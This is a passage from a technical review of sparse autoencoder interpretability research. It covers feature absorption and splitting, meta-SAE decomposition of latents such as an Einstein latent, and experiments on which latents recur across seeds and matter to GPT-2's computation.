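Suppose a model represents "dog" and "labrador" as two perpendicular directions of length one, and text about labradors activates both. An SAE with one latent for each direction needs a total activation of 2 to reconstruct this text. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions gives the same reconstruction with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The combined latent therefore incurs a lower L1 penalty, and also a lower penalty on the number of active latents. The "dog" latent then fires only on dogs of other breeds.

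In feature absorption, a general latent stops firing on some of the cases it should cover because a more specific latent represents its direction in those cases. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *A is for Absorption* and showed it in a Gemma Scope SAE, where the latent for words starting with S did not fire on "short" and a separate latent for "short" fired instead. If the SAE has enough latents for every dog breed, a general "dog" latent can disappear altogether, which is feature splitting.

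To show that hierarchy is the cause, Chanin and colleagues built activations from four known, perpendicular features and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all of them. They then made the second feature fire only when the first did, and changed nothing else. The latent for the first feature stopped firing whenever the second was present, and the latent for the second pointed in a direction that mixed the two features. The other two latents were unaffected.

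In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) derives a general condition that explains both absorption and splitting. The analysis covers dictionary learning with an L1 penalty and gives each input its best activations, without requiring an encoder to compute them.

For a parent and child the argument is short. Let $z_p$ and $z_c$ be the activations of the two latents and $w_p$ and $w_c$ their directions, with the parent active whenever the child is. For any small positive number $\varepsilon$,

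$$z_p w_p + z_c w_c = (z_p - \varepsilon z_c)\,w_p + z_c\,(w_c + \varepsilon w_p)$$

The right-hand side gives the same reconstruction, but moves a little of the parent's direction into the child. The parent's activation falls by $\varepsilon z_c$ and stays positive. The child's vector gets longer, by about $\varepsilon\cos(w_p, w_c)$, so after rescaling it to length one its activation rises by about $\varepsilon z_c \cos(w_p, w_c)$. The total activation changes by

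$$-\varepsilon z_c\,\bigl(1 - \cos(w_p, w_c)\bigr)$$

This is negative unless the two directions are identical, so a dictionary with separate parent and child latents can always be improved, regardless of how the model represents the hierarchy.

Dorrell's condition extends this to any pair of latents, $d$ and $j$. If $\mu_j$ is the average activation of $j$, and $j$ is inactive on at least some inputs, an optimal dictionary must satisfy

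$$\min_{z_d = 0}\left(\frac{z_j}{\mu_j} - 1\right)\ \le\ -\cos(w_d, w_j)\ \le\ \max_{z_d = 0}\left(\frac{z_j}{\mu_j} - 1\right)$$

where the minimum and maximum run over the inputs on which $d$ is inactive. If $d$ is "dog" and $j$ is "labrador", then $z_j$ is zero on all of those inputs. Both bounds are −1, so the cosine has to be 1. If the two latents are unrelated, each still ranges from zero to high values while the other is off, and any angle is allowed. Mutually exclusive breeds also pass, provided that each is absent at least half the time. Splitting turns an unstable parent and child into a stable set of exclusive categories.

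The condition is restrictive only for strict hierarchies. If "labrador" fires even once at twice its average activation while "dog" is off, the bounds become −1 and 1, which allow any angle. Real concepts often have such exceptions, so the theorem doesn't show that every general latent must disappear.

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. On text like the SAE's training data, he found no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents, as the theory predicts. When the same SAE processed French or German Wikipedia, or computer code, violations appeared and tended to be hierarchical. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words fired whenever a latent for "as" or "like" did. Since the objective rules out strict hierarchies, their absence from an SAE is poor evidence that the language model lacks them. The condition is necessary for an optimum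 but doesn't guarantee one, and the derivation doesn't cover the encoders of real SAEs.

### Does splitting ever end?

With an L1 penalty and no limit on width, Dorrell shows that splitting can continue until the dictionary resembles a list of its training data. Suppose that an input activates two latents with activations $a_1$ and $a_2$, and that their directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ differ. By the triangle inequality,

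$$\|a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2\| < a_1 + a_2$$

A new latent in the direction of the combined vector would reconstruct the input equally well with less total activation. With enough latents, every input can have its own latent.

Inputs that lie on the same ray from the decoder's offset $b^{dec}$ can share one latent, because they differ only in how strongly it fires. Inputs very close to the offset need no latent, and a stronger penalty widens the region where this holds. When Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on points arranged in a two-dimensional cross, only four latents were active, one for each arm.

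Language-model activations are unlikely to lie on a few rays, but real dictionaries are far from the theorem's limit. Leask's widest GPT-2 dictionary has 98,304 latents and was trained on 300 million tokens, or about 3,000 tokens per latent. The theorem shows that splitting under the L1 objective has no natural stopping point at the model's own list of features. It doesn't predict how much splitting occurs between, say, 100,000 and 1 million latents.

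Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that splitting did level off in a small network. They compare the problem to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. Their network had 64 hidden neurons and learned three parity tasks of four bits each, in which it had to determine whether the number of ones among certain bits was odd or even. Such tasks need only a limited number of features, so a count that kept growing would be an artefact of the SAE.

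They trained SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents and measured the effective number of features, $F$. This uses the effective rank formula from the previous section, with each latent's share of the total activation replacing each singular value's share. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1 or more, $F$ levelled off as the dictionary grew. At 0.01, it kept rising throughout the range. A coefficient of 10 suppressed the features entirely. These results fit Dorrell's analysis, in which a stronger penalty reduces the number of latents worth having.

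The plateau is weaker evidence than a plateau in the number of latents would be, because $F$ gives little weight to latents that contribute little activation. If a latent with 1% of the total activation splits into three equal parts, $F$ rises by only about 1.1%. Many rare latents could split without changing the curve much. Bereska and colleagues recommend using $F$ mainly to compare networks under identical SAE settings, since its absolute value depends on the dictionary. A toy task with a few bits also can't show whether or where a language model's count would level off.

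Even unlimited splitting would not isolate every concept. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of activation vectors. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so requiring several latents to fire together selects a convex region, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. If a child concept lies at both ends of a line and the rest of its parent lies in the middle, any such region that contains both ends also contains the middle. No number of latents firing together can then separate the child from the rest of its parent.

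Combinations of latents also reduce the need for width. With one latent per concept, a million concepts require a million latents. If a concept can correspond to one latent or a pair, 1,415 latents provide enough combinations. Zhang and colleagues stress that this is only a count, and that the combinations need not select distinct or meaningful regions. Still, a narrow dictionary may distinguish a fine concept through several latents, even if no single latent represents it.

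### A parent latent that disappears and returns

Peng and colleagues argue that wider dictionaries approach a fixed list. Their evidence comes from SAEs trained on the output of two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn each text into a single vector. These SAEs learned from one vector for each of 90 million texts, whereas the SAEs discussed so far learned from the activity inside a language model at each token. Peng and colleagues describe the residual stream as a natural next place to test their theory.

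The theory assumes that each embedding is a sparse sum of fixed directions, called atoms, with at most $K$ active at once. It predicts that a narrow dictionary should recover the most common atoms and a wider one should keep them and add rarer ones. This should hold if the SAE has the right sparsity, the data are varied enough and training comes close to the best possible reconstruction.

The guarantee is weak because it covers only atoms that occur more often than a constant multiple of the total frequency of all atoms outside the dictionary's $m$ most common. If the frequency of the $i$-th atom falls as $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ above 1, the number of atoms covered grows as $m^{1-1/\alpha}$. For $\alpha = 2$ and a width of 131,072, this is about 362 atoms, up to an unknown constant factor. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of atoms than the guarantee covers.

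Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs at nine widths from 512 to 131,072. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, about 73% of the directions for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match above 0.7 in every wider SAE. Matching latents by their activations instead gave 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron.

These figures are consistent with the stitching results, because a wider dictionary can keep most of a narrower one's latents and still consist largely of new ones. Peng's 70% is the share of a narrower dictionary's latents that survive in wider ones, while Leask's 43% is the share of a wider dictionary's latents that are missing from a narrower one.

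The theory also predicts what should happen to a parent latent as the dictionary gets wider. For a family made up of "pet", "dog" and "cat", a dictionary with room for one latent learns a mixture that fires on the whole family. With room for two, it does best to learn "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and the general latent disappears. With room for three, it can represent the parent and each child separately, so the general latent returns.

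One of their examples follows this course. The table shows how often the latent that best tracks the prefix "a" in the Gemini SAEs fires on four more specific prefixes:

| Width | $k$ | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At a width of 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" cover most of those cases instead of the general latent, and each also contains part of the direction for "a". At 131,072, the general latent covers nearly all of them again, and the specific latents remain. Across three hierarchies (prefixes, places and species), latents matched the categories at each level best at one of the two largest widths.

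The main problem with this evidence is that the widest SAE in the table had four times as many active latents per input as the narrower two. When Peng and colleagues raised $k$ in the narrower SAEs to match, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from too tight a limit on active latents. The experiment therefore supports the claim that parents and children can coexist in one dictionary, but not the claim that greater width alone brings the parent back.

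Peng and colleagues' description of the widest latents as "atoms" needs similar caution. They use the latents of the widest Gemini SAE as stand-ins for the atoms when showing how narrower latents mix them, so the widest latents look atomic by construction. A still wider SAE might divide them. The firing rates in the table do not depend on this choice, and neither does their finding that the median cosine between the latents for different "a" prefixes fell from 0.144 at a width of 32,768 to 0.008 at 131,072. This drop suggests that the specific latents no longer share a parent direction, although $k$ also doubled between those widths.

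The conflict with Dorrell's result comes largely from the objective. An L1 penalty charges for every unit of activation, so merging a parent into its child always saves something. A TopK SAE pays nothing for using a latent as long as it stays within $k$, so it can fire both. With strict hierarchies, however, TopK leaves the child's direction undetermined. For any $\lambda \ge 0$,

$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \lambda a_p)$$

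Here $a_p$ and $a_c$ are the atomic directions of the parent and child. Both sides use the same latents on the same inputs, but the child points in a different direction. If $a_p$ and $a_c$ are perpendicular and $\lambda = 1.5$, the cosine between the two versions of the child is 0.55. Two SAEs could therefore learn parent and child latents that fire on the same inputs, and the child latents would still fail to match at a cosine threshold of 0.7.

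On GPT-2 and Pythia, a higher $k$, which allows more active latents, made latents less likely to reappear under another seed. When Chanin and colleagues used Gemma Scope latents to identify the first letter of a word, latents from SAEs with a low L0 rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. At a higher L0, latents fired on more of the right words but also on more of the wrong ones. The best results came at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. They found absorption in every SAE they tested and concluded that changing the width or sparsity was unlikely to be enough to remove it.

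Width also has no consistent effect on how useful a dictionary is. Leask and colleagues used single latents from their GPT-2 SAEs to predict properties such as a text's language or a review's sentiment, and the best width varied across the eight datasets. They also tested whether removing the latents most relevant to one concept would damage a classifier for that concept but leave classifiers for other concepts intact. Scores on this test generally fell as the dictionary got wider, though not at every step, so the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error can be a poor choice for removing a concept cleanly.

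## Decomposing latents with a second autoencoder

Stitching revealed latents in wider dictionaries that lie close to several latents of a narrower one, as if combining them. Swapping such a latent in and out does not show what it consists of, so researchers trained a meta-SAE on the wider SAE's decoder directions. They used the result to argue that SAE latents are not atomic.

### Why sparsity rewards combinations

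Leask and colleagues illustrate the motive with coloured shapes. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction, and every input shows one shape in one colour. An SAE with six latents can learn one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square needs two active latents. An SAE with nine latents can learn one for each combination, so a blue square needs only one active latent. Both reconstruct the inputs equally well, but the nine-latent dictionary is sparser, so training favours it if the dictionary is large enough.

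An SAE needs 200 latents to represent a hundred colours and a hundred shapes separately, but 10,000 to represent every combination. Only a wide dictionary has room for the combinations, or at least the common ones, so we should expect more compound latents as width grows. This differs from the splitting of hierarchies in the previous section, where "Labrador" cannot occur without "dog". Blue and square are independent, and the network may well use them separately.

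A combined latent that fires only on blue squares would pass the usual checks, because it is monosemantic and an automated explanation of it should score well. In the forum post that introduced the second autoencoder, *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues (2024) stress that a monosemantic latent need not be atomic.

The decoder can still give the combination away. If the colour directions $c_i$ and the shape directions $s_j$ are all perpendicular and of length one, the nine combined latents have the decoder directions

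$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(c_i + s_j)$$

Combining six vectors two at a time is enough to rebuild all nine of these directions, but six vectors could not rebuild nine perpendicular ones. If a small dictionary reconstructs the decoder directions sparsely, that is therefore evidence that the directions share parts.

### Training an SAE on decoder directions

A meta-SAE approximates the decoder direction $w_i$ of latent $i$ as

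$$w_i \approx b + \sum_j g_j(w_i)\,v_j$$

where $v_j$ is the decoder direction of meta-latent $j$, $g_j(w_i)$ is the activation of that meta-latent on latent $i$ (zero for most $j$), and $b$ is an offset. No text enters the training. Each latent of the original SAE supplies one example, however often it fires.

Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE on the decoder directions of the 49,152-latent GPT-2 SAE from their stitching experiments, which gave them 49,152 training examples of 768 numbers each. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used BatchTopK with an average of four active meta-latents per latent. Because there were so few examples, they made 2,000 passes over them. The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions.

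With these settings, the average meta-latent is active on about 85 latents, so it has to capture something that many latents share. If the 49,152 directions were unrelated, a meta-SAE of this size could copy about 5% of them exactly and would capture little of the rest. The 55% result is well above that baseline, but the baseline is too easy to beat. SAEs place their latents where the activations vary most, and directions concentrated in the same part of the space are easier to compress even if none of them is a compound.

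### Einstein, rugby and Android

Leask and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to interpret the meta-latents. They first had it explain each SAE latent in the usual way. Then, for each meta-latent, they gave it the explanations and strongest examples of the latents on which that meta-latent is active, and asked what those latents had in common.

Their best-known example is a latent that fires on references to Albert Einstein. The right-hand columns of the table draw on the six latents of a 3,072-latent SAE closest to the Einstein latent, and give one on a similar topic where there is one. Bussmann and colleagues list both sets, but the pairing by topic is approximate.

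| Meta-latent | Activation | Similar latent in the narrower SAE | Cosine with the Einstein latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 | Science and scientists | 0.39 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 | Prominent figures | 0.37 |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 | Astronomical terms, especially the Moon, asteroids and spacecraft | 0.30 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 | Germany or Germans | 0.31 |
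| Electricity and energy | 0.20 | Economics, mathematics or physics | 0.39 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 | None | |

The parts are plausible, though the fifth may be a poor fit because Einstein worked mainly on relativity and quantum mechanics. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that these topics were too rare to get a meta-latent of their own.

In two other examples, the components reflect association and spelling as well as meaning. A latent for rugby decomposes into sports activities, sports leagues, words starting with R, references to Ireland, and activities in general. One for the Android operating system decomposes into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Californian cities aren't part of what Android means, but the two probably appear in the same articles.

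Bussmann and colleagues call some of their examples slightly cherry-picked. They also decomposed randomly chosen latents, including one that fires on "parted ways" and "parted company". It had meta-latents for ending or stopping, phrases such as "ramp down", parts and portions, crossings, and collaborations. They could not make sense of some meta-latents. The most frequent one is active on 2% of the SAE's latents and has no clear meaning. They suspect it is an average direction for whatever the other meta-latents fail to explain.

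A larger test used 1,000 randomly chosen latents. For each one, GPT-4o-mini read the explanations of the meta-latents active on it and had to pick the latent's own explanation out of five, four of which came from random latents. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The result shows that meta-latents are usually related to the latent they decompose, but it is weaker evidence that the latent is made up of them. A broad topic is often enough to distinguish a latent from four random alternatives. For example, a meta-latent for "sport" would be enough to identify a rugby latent in a list that also has latents for legal citations and Arabic script. The test is also slightly circular, because the explanation of a meta-latent is based on the latents it is active on, including the one being tested. This probably matters little on average, with about 85 latents per meta-latent,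 but it would matter more for a meta-latent that is active on only a handful.

### Meta-latents resemble the latents of a narrower SAE

The match with the narrower SAE in the Einstein table holds more generally. Many meta-latents have no latent with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in the 49,152-latent SAE on which the meta-SAE was trained, but they often have one in the 3,072-latent SAE, which is close to the meta-SAE in size.

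To check this, Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's decoder direction with the most similar direction from ordinary SAEs with 768 to 6,144 latents and retrained only the encoder. The meta-SAE then reconstructed the wide SAE's decoder only slightly worse than before. They conclude that latents in larger SAEs are compositions of latents from smaller ones.

This is Bussmann and colleagues' strongest result, because the replacement directions come from SAEs trained on GPT-2's activations and never on another SAE's decoder. The parts are therefore not an artifact of the meta-SAE. The agreement is far from complete, though. They linked any two latents of the wide SAE that shared a meta-latent, then made an equal number of links between its latents that were both close to the same latent in the 3,072-latent SAE. Only about 29% of the links coincided.

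A meta-SAE can also show what happens when a latent splits. Bussmann and colleagues trained another meta-SAE on the decoders of all eight GPT-2 SAEs together. In the SAE with 24,576 latents, a latent for the word "talk" has one active meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In the SAE with 49,152 latents, it splits into seven latents. The paper describes six of these, and all six keep that meta-latent. Most also add others. For example, the latent for phrases like "let's talk about" adds one for "let's" or "I want to" and one for "regarding a topic". We would expect this pattern if specific latents carry the direction of the general latent they replace.

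The broad latent may look simple partly because of how Bussmann and colleagues trained this meta-SAE. Latents close to those of narrower SAEs occur several times among its training examples, as they point out, so it is useful to give them a meta-latent of their own.

### Does it follow that latents are not atomic?

Paulo and Belrose cite it as established that SAE features are not atomic, because a meta-SAE can decompose them. The evidence falls short of that conclusion in three ways.

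The decomposition leaves about 45% of the variance unexplained. If the Einstein latent's six meta-latents were perpendicular and of length one, they would account for about 37% of its squared length. The true figure depends on the offset and on how much the six overlap. Bussmann and colleagues write that Einstein is "greater than the sum of his meta-latents", and that the remainder may be unique to him or may itself decompose. If it is unique, the wide SAE's latent contains something that no combination of general concepts provides, so a list of its parts can't replace it.

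We have no more reason to treat meta-latents as final units than to treat the original latents that way, because researchers also choose the meta-SAE's width and its limit on active units. In the coloured-shapes example, a meta-SAE with six latents, two active at a time, learns colours and shapes. With nine latents, one active at a time, it would copy the nine combinations and make each look indivisible. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that a meta-SAE as wide as the original SAE would simply learn the same latents, and that meta-latents may be common compositions of compositions. They would not be surprised if meta-latents were about as atomic as the latents of an ordinary SAE of the same width.

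Even with the right width, the parts need not be unique. For any vector $u$,

$$c_i + s_j = (c_i + u) + (s_j - u)$$

A meta-SAE could therefore add the same vector to every colour, subtract it from every shape, and reconstruct all nine combinations just as well. BatchTopK does not penalize the size of the activations, so it does not favour any one version. The seed could determine which version the meta-SAE learns, as it does for ordinary latents. Bussmann and colleagues list as a limitation that they studied only one meta-SAE, trained on one SAE at one point in one small model, so their results do not show how far meta-latents reappear under another seed.

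The most important limitation for conclusions about the model itself is that decomposing a latent's decoder direction doesn't show whether the model uses the parts separately. Bussmann and colleagues argue that when a model processes a mention of Einstein, it probably also represents scientist, German and famous person. Since these always accompany Einstein, the sparsest solution is a single latent that adds all of them at once, so the SAE would be fusing parts that the model handles separately. But a model could equally have one direction for Einstein that lies near those for other scientists and other Germans, because that makes similar predictions easy, without ever using the parts on their own. Both cases would produce much the same decoder directions, which are the meta-SAE's only data.

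Bussmann and colleagues relate this to a dispute in the philosophy of concepts. On the containment model, a complex concept has other concepts as parts. On the inferential model, it is only related to them, typically in that a person who has the concept is disposed to infer the others. They lean towards containment when they call some latents more atomic than others, but they take no firm position. They suggest that if the inferential model fits better, latents would be nodes in a network of relations with no most basic level.

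One commenter in the forum discussion suspected that a small, lossy meta-SAE could be trained even on an ideal dictionary, by dropping rare properties, and asked for a mathematical statement of what SAE latents should be like. The author replied that an ideal dictionary would have no structure relating its features, so a meta-SAE would find nothing, but was unsure whether such a dictionary is possible or desirable. The commenter is right that a meta-SAE can be trained on any dictionary, and the author is right that it would score badly on unrelated directions, so the score needs a baseline. But the reply assumes that a model's true features would be geometrically unrelated, which is much of what is in dispute.

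Another commenter asked how a meta-SAE differs from an ordinary SAE with 2,304 latents. An ordinary SAE learns from tokens, so common concepts dominate its training. A meta-SAE counts every latent once, so it should describe common concepts more coarsely and rare ones more finely. The author found this plausible and added that meta-SAE training also favours concepts that split into many latents, because they help to predict all of those latents. He expected similar results from expressing a wide SAE's latents as sparse sums of a narrower SAE's latents, but nobody had checked.

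### Moving part of Tokyo to Paris

Only an intervention can show whether the parts of a latent affect the model's output separately. Bussmann and colleagues tried one on GPT-2 Small, using a 49,152-latent SAE that has one latent for Tokyo and one for Paris. When they switched off the Tokyo latent and switched on the Paris latent, the model placed Tokyo in France and in Europe, and gave its language as French and its currency as the euro.

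They then edited the Tokyo latent through its meta-latents. In the three edits below they removed the same three meta-latents (city references, names starting with T, and references to Japan) and added one from Paris:

| Meta-latent added | Attributes of Tokyo that changed |
|---|---|
| Features of Romance languages, such as accents | Language, currency |
| The letters "-us" | Country, language, currency |
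| French city names and regions | Country, language, continent, currency |

The edit in the top row gives Tokyo a new language and currency but leaves it in Japan, which swapping whole latents cannot do. This is some evidence that the model responds to the parts separately. However, the edit also weakened the model's preference for "Japan" over "France" as the completion of the sentence. "Japan" was about 300 times as likely as "France" before the edit and less than three times as likely afterwards.

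The labels also predict the effects poorly. When the part labelled as references to Japan was removed and one for Romance languages was added, the model still placed Tokyo in Japan. Adding the part for the letters "-us" instead made the model place Tokyo in France. Bussmann and colleagues note that Paris is the only major capital whose name ends in that sound, though the lesser capitals Vilnius and Damascus also do, but they find this explanation unsatisfactory.

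They found these edits by trying every combination of the two cities' meta-latents, with four to remove and four to add. The 256 combinations produced four of the fifteen possible patterns of change. Searching that many vectors might produce some selective edits regardless of what the vectors represented. A fair control would run the same search with random directions or with the latents of a narrower SAE, and they report neither. They describe the test as informal. It covered only a few cities, and they did not measure how the edits affected the rest of the model's behaviour.

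### Decomposability as a measure

The share of variance that meta-latents explain can be used to compare dictionaries, whatever meta-latents are. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, used it to test the Matryoshka design, in which each of several nested dictionaries must reconstruct the activations on its own. They trained meta-SAEs on Matryoshka and ordinary BatchTopK dictionaries of up to 36,864 latents, matched for sparsity. At the largest size, the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the BatchTopK decoder but only 42% of the Matryoshka one. The BatchTopK figure rose with width, while the Matryoshka figure stayed about constant. This fits the idea that wide dictionaries accumulate combinations unless the training objective discourages them.

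This 55% is not comparable with the 55% that Leask and colleagues found, because these meta-SAEs were a quarter of the size of the SAE they decomposed, while the one for GPT-2 was about a twentieth. A meta-SAE a quarter of the size could explain roughly 25% of the variance of unrelated directions just by copying a quarter of them. The two designs still rank in the same order, but neither figure measures what share of the latents are compounds.

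The same researchers also used a measure that needs less computation, the average cosine between each decoder direction and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary. It was again lower for Matryoshka SAEs, and *Tree SAE* (2026) uses it to measure feature composition. The average can be low even when the latents are compounds that a meta-SAE could decompose. If the latents for "blue square" and "blue circle" each consist of two equal, perpendicular parts and share only the "blue" part, their cosine is 0.5. If every latent consisted of four such parts and shared at most one with any other latent, no cosine would exceed 0.25, although a meta-SAE could rebuild every latent exactly. Conversely, two near-copies of an indivisible latent have a cosine close to 1, although neither is a compound.

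### Training against the meta-SAE

If a meta-SAE can detect compounds, training could penalise them. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains the two autoencoders together. Let $\hat{w}_i$ be the meta-SAE's reconstruction of the decoder direction $w_i$. Each latent incurs a decomposability penalty

$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\|w_i - \hat{w}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

and the average of $p_i$ over the dictionary, times a weight $\lambda_2$, joins the main SAE's loss. The penalty is 1 when the meta-SAE rebuilds the direction perfectly and falls as the error grows. The constant $\sigma^2$ sets how quickly. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and directions of length one, a latent whose squared length the meta-SAE captures in full has a penalty of 1, one that it captures to 55% has 0.64, and one that it misses altogether has 0.37.

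Training alternates between the main SAE and the meta-SAE. For ten steps, the main SAE learns while the meta-SAE stays fixed, and the penalty pushes each decoder direction away from the meta-SAE's current reconstruction of it. For the next five steps, the meta-SAE learns to reconstruct the new directions. The main SAE therefore has to keep finding directions that the meta-SAE cannot reconstruct from shared parts.

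Levinson tested this on GPT-2 Large with 20,480 latents, 1,800 meta-latents and 100 million tokens. He compared the result with an SAE trained alone, using the phi coefficient and the fuzzing score. The phi coefficient is the correlation between two latents' firing, counting only whether each is on or off. Its average absolute value over all pairs should fall if latents overlap less. The fuzzing score measures how well a language model can use a latent's explanation to tell a real example from an altered one, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means guessing.

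| | SAE alone | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of phi | 0.00227 | 7.5% lower |
| Average fuzzing score | 0.230 | 0.248 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.097 | 9.3% higher |
| Rise in the language model's loss when it runs on the reconstruction | 2.5% | 3.1% |

Joint training has modest drawbacks and modest benefits. It gave the better fuzzing score in only 51.6% of the matched pairs of latents. With more than 20,000 pairs, the average difference is statistically reliable, but a typical latent hardly benefits.

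The penalty may reduce phi by less than the reported 7.5%. To estimate how much phi varies between runs, Levinson trained four more SAEs without the penalty. Their phi averaged about 0.00215, with a spread of only 0.00001. A 7.5% reduction from 0.00227 gives 0.00210, which is only about 2% below that average. Unless he measured phi differently for those four, most of the reported reduction is due to a baseline with an unusually high phi.

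He also writes that the effect grows steadily with the penalty weight, but his results contradict this. Phi fell by 1.5% to 7.5% at $\lambda_2 = 0.1$ and 0.3, but at $\lambda_2 = 1$ it rose by 2.6% to 3.8% for every value of $\sigma^2$, and reconstruction error rose by 13% to 20%.

Levinson's examples don't settle whether the new latents are more atomic or just narrower. The SAE trained alone had one latent for the word "too", with a fuzzing score of 0.73. Joint training produced one latent for "too" meaning excess (0.68) and another for "too" meaning "also" (0.17). He argues that a latent that blended several meanings should fire together with several distinct latents in the new dictionary, and the original "too" latent does. However, ordinary feature splitting would produce the same pattern. A more direct check would be to train a fresh meta-SAE on the finished dictionary and see whether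 it explains less variance, but Levinson relies on phi and the fuzzing scores.

On Gemma 2 9B, a larger model, the same settings raised the fuzzing score by 8.6% on about 1,000 random latents. Levinson calls this result directional because those SAEs had not finished training. No other setting he tried on this model gave a clear improvement.

Levinson attributes the failure at $\lambda_2 = 1$ to a strong penalty forcing directions apart even where their shared geometry reflects real structure in the data. A weaker penalty presumably does this to some extent. If the model itself represents related things with related directions, a dictionary that resists decomposition would describe the model less faithfully. The penalty does not distinguish these directions from combinations that the SAE learned because they let it use fewer latents.

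## Which latents carry weight in the model's computation

Disagreement between seeds would matter less if the latents that fail to recur had little effect on the language model, because every dictionary would then contain the latents with larger effects. To test this, researchers have to measure a latent's effect on the model separately from whether it recurs and whether it has a good explanation. For each of these three properties, experiments have found latents that have it but lack at least one of the other two.

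### What unstable latents respond to

In Gerasimov and colleagues' main GPT-2 experiment, about 52% of the dictionary's latents are stable and about 10% are unstable. The average stable latent fires on 0.44% of tokens, and the average unstable one on 0.18%. Very high activations are also more common among stable latents. Based on these averages, about 38 of the 64 latents active on a typical token are stable and about three are unstable.

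The two groups also respond to different things. Gerasimov and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, an open language model, to write an explanation of each latent. They then counted how often certain words appeared in the explanations that scored above 0.7. The columns group latents by how often they reappear under other seeds:

| Word in the explanation | Below 5% of runs | 5% to 10% | 90% to 95% | 95% or more |
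|---|---|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 20.9% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 8.2% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 20.5% | 31.3% | 32.0% |
| "construction" | 0.8% | 3.2% | 6.6% | 6.0% |

Typical explanations of unstable latents are "the substring 'Tro' at the start of words" and "words ending in the substring '-el'". Stable latents have explanations such as reflexive pronouns, words about storage containers, and the phrase "no longer". After seeing 100 labelled explanations, GPT-5 sorted another 100 into the two groups with 88% accuracy, without being told what the labels meant.

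The share of explanations that mention "starting" drops from 27.6% to 8.2% between the first two columns, so the spelling patterns are found mainly in latents that almost never reappear. But a latent for words that begin with "Tro" has few tokens to fire on, and these counts don't separate the effect of rarity from that of instability. Spelling may also be useful to a model that receives rare words in fragments and has to combine them.

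### Masking stable and unstable latents

To measure how much each group contributes, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of latents and rebuilt the activations from the rest. They switched off $4N$ unstable latents for every $N$ stable ones because unstable latents are less active. At the average firing rates, $4N$ unstable latents fire about 1.6 times as often as $N$ stable ones, so the comparison favors the unstable latents.

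They measured explained variance on held-out text. They also replaced GPT-2's layer 7 activation with the masked reconstruction and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. They repeated each measurement with ten random draws, once as described and once after rescaling each masked vector to the length of the unmasked reconstruction. Without rescaling, some of the damage could come from the vector being shorter.

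Masking unstable latents barely changed the explained variance and raised the next-token loss only modestly, even when the researchers masked many of them. Masking far fewer stable latents worsened both measures much more. In a separate comparison, stable latents were much more likely than unstable ones to have a close match in a dictionary trained on the next layer, which suggests that GPT-2 tends to pass their directions on to that layer.

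### What masking leaves open

Explained variance adds little to what the activations already show. Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the SAE's reconstruction error and let $r = \sum_{i \in M} f_i w_i$ be the sum of the contributions from the masked set $M$. Masking changes the squared error from $\|e\|^2$ to

$$\|e + r\|^2 = \|e\|^2 + 2\,e \cdot r + \|r\|^2$$

If the reconstruction error is roughly perpendicular to the masked contributions, masking them increases the squared error by about their squared size. Latents that fire often and strongly therefore matter more for reconstruction, regardless of how GPT-2 uses them. The next-token loss is better evidence of which latents matter to the model's computation, because it depends on how the later layers use the activation.

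That test still runs GPT-2 on the SAE's reconstruction, which leaves out 10.8% of the variance before any masking. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, recommend subtracting a latent's contribution from the model's real activation instead. Since $x = \hat{x} + e$,

$$x - r = (\hat{x} - r) + e$$

so the two interventions differ by exactly the reconstruction error. Both groups of latents lose the same error in the masking experiment, so the comparison between them remains fair. But the later layers are nonlinear, and a latent's effect could be larger or smaller when the missing 10.8% is present.

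The measurement is also an average over ordinary text, so a latent that fires on one token in ten thousand can determine the next word there and barely change the average loss. This limits what the result means for the safety argument, which requires a list that includes mechanisms active only on rare inputs. The experiment supports the claim that seeds agree on most of what GPT-2 uses on typical text, but it doesn't show that an investigator can ignore the rest.

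### Good explanations of latents that do not recur

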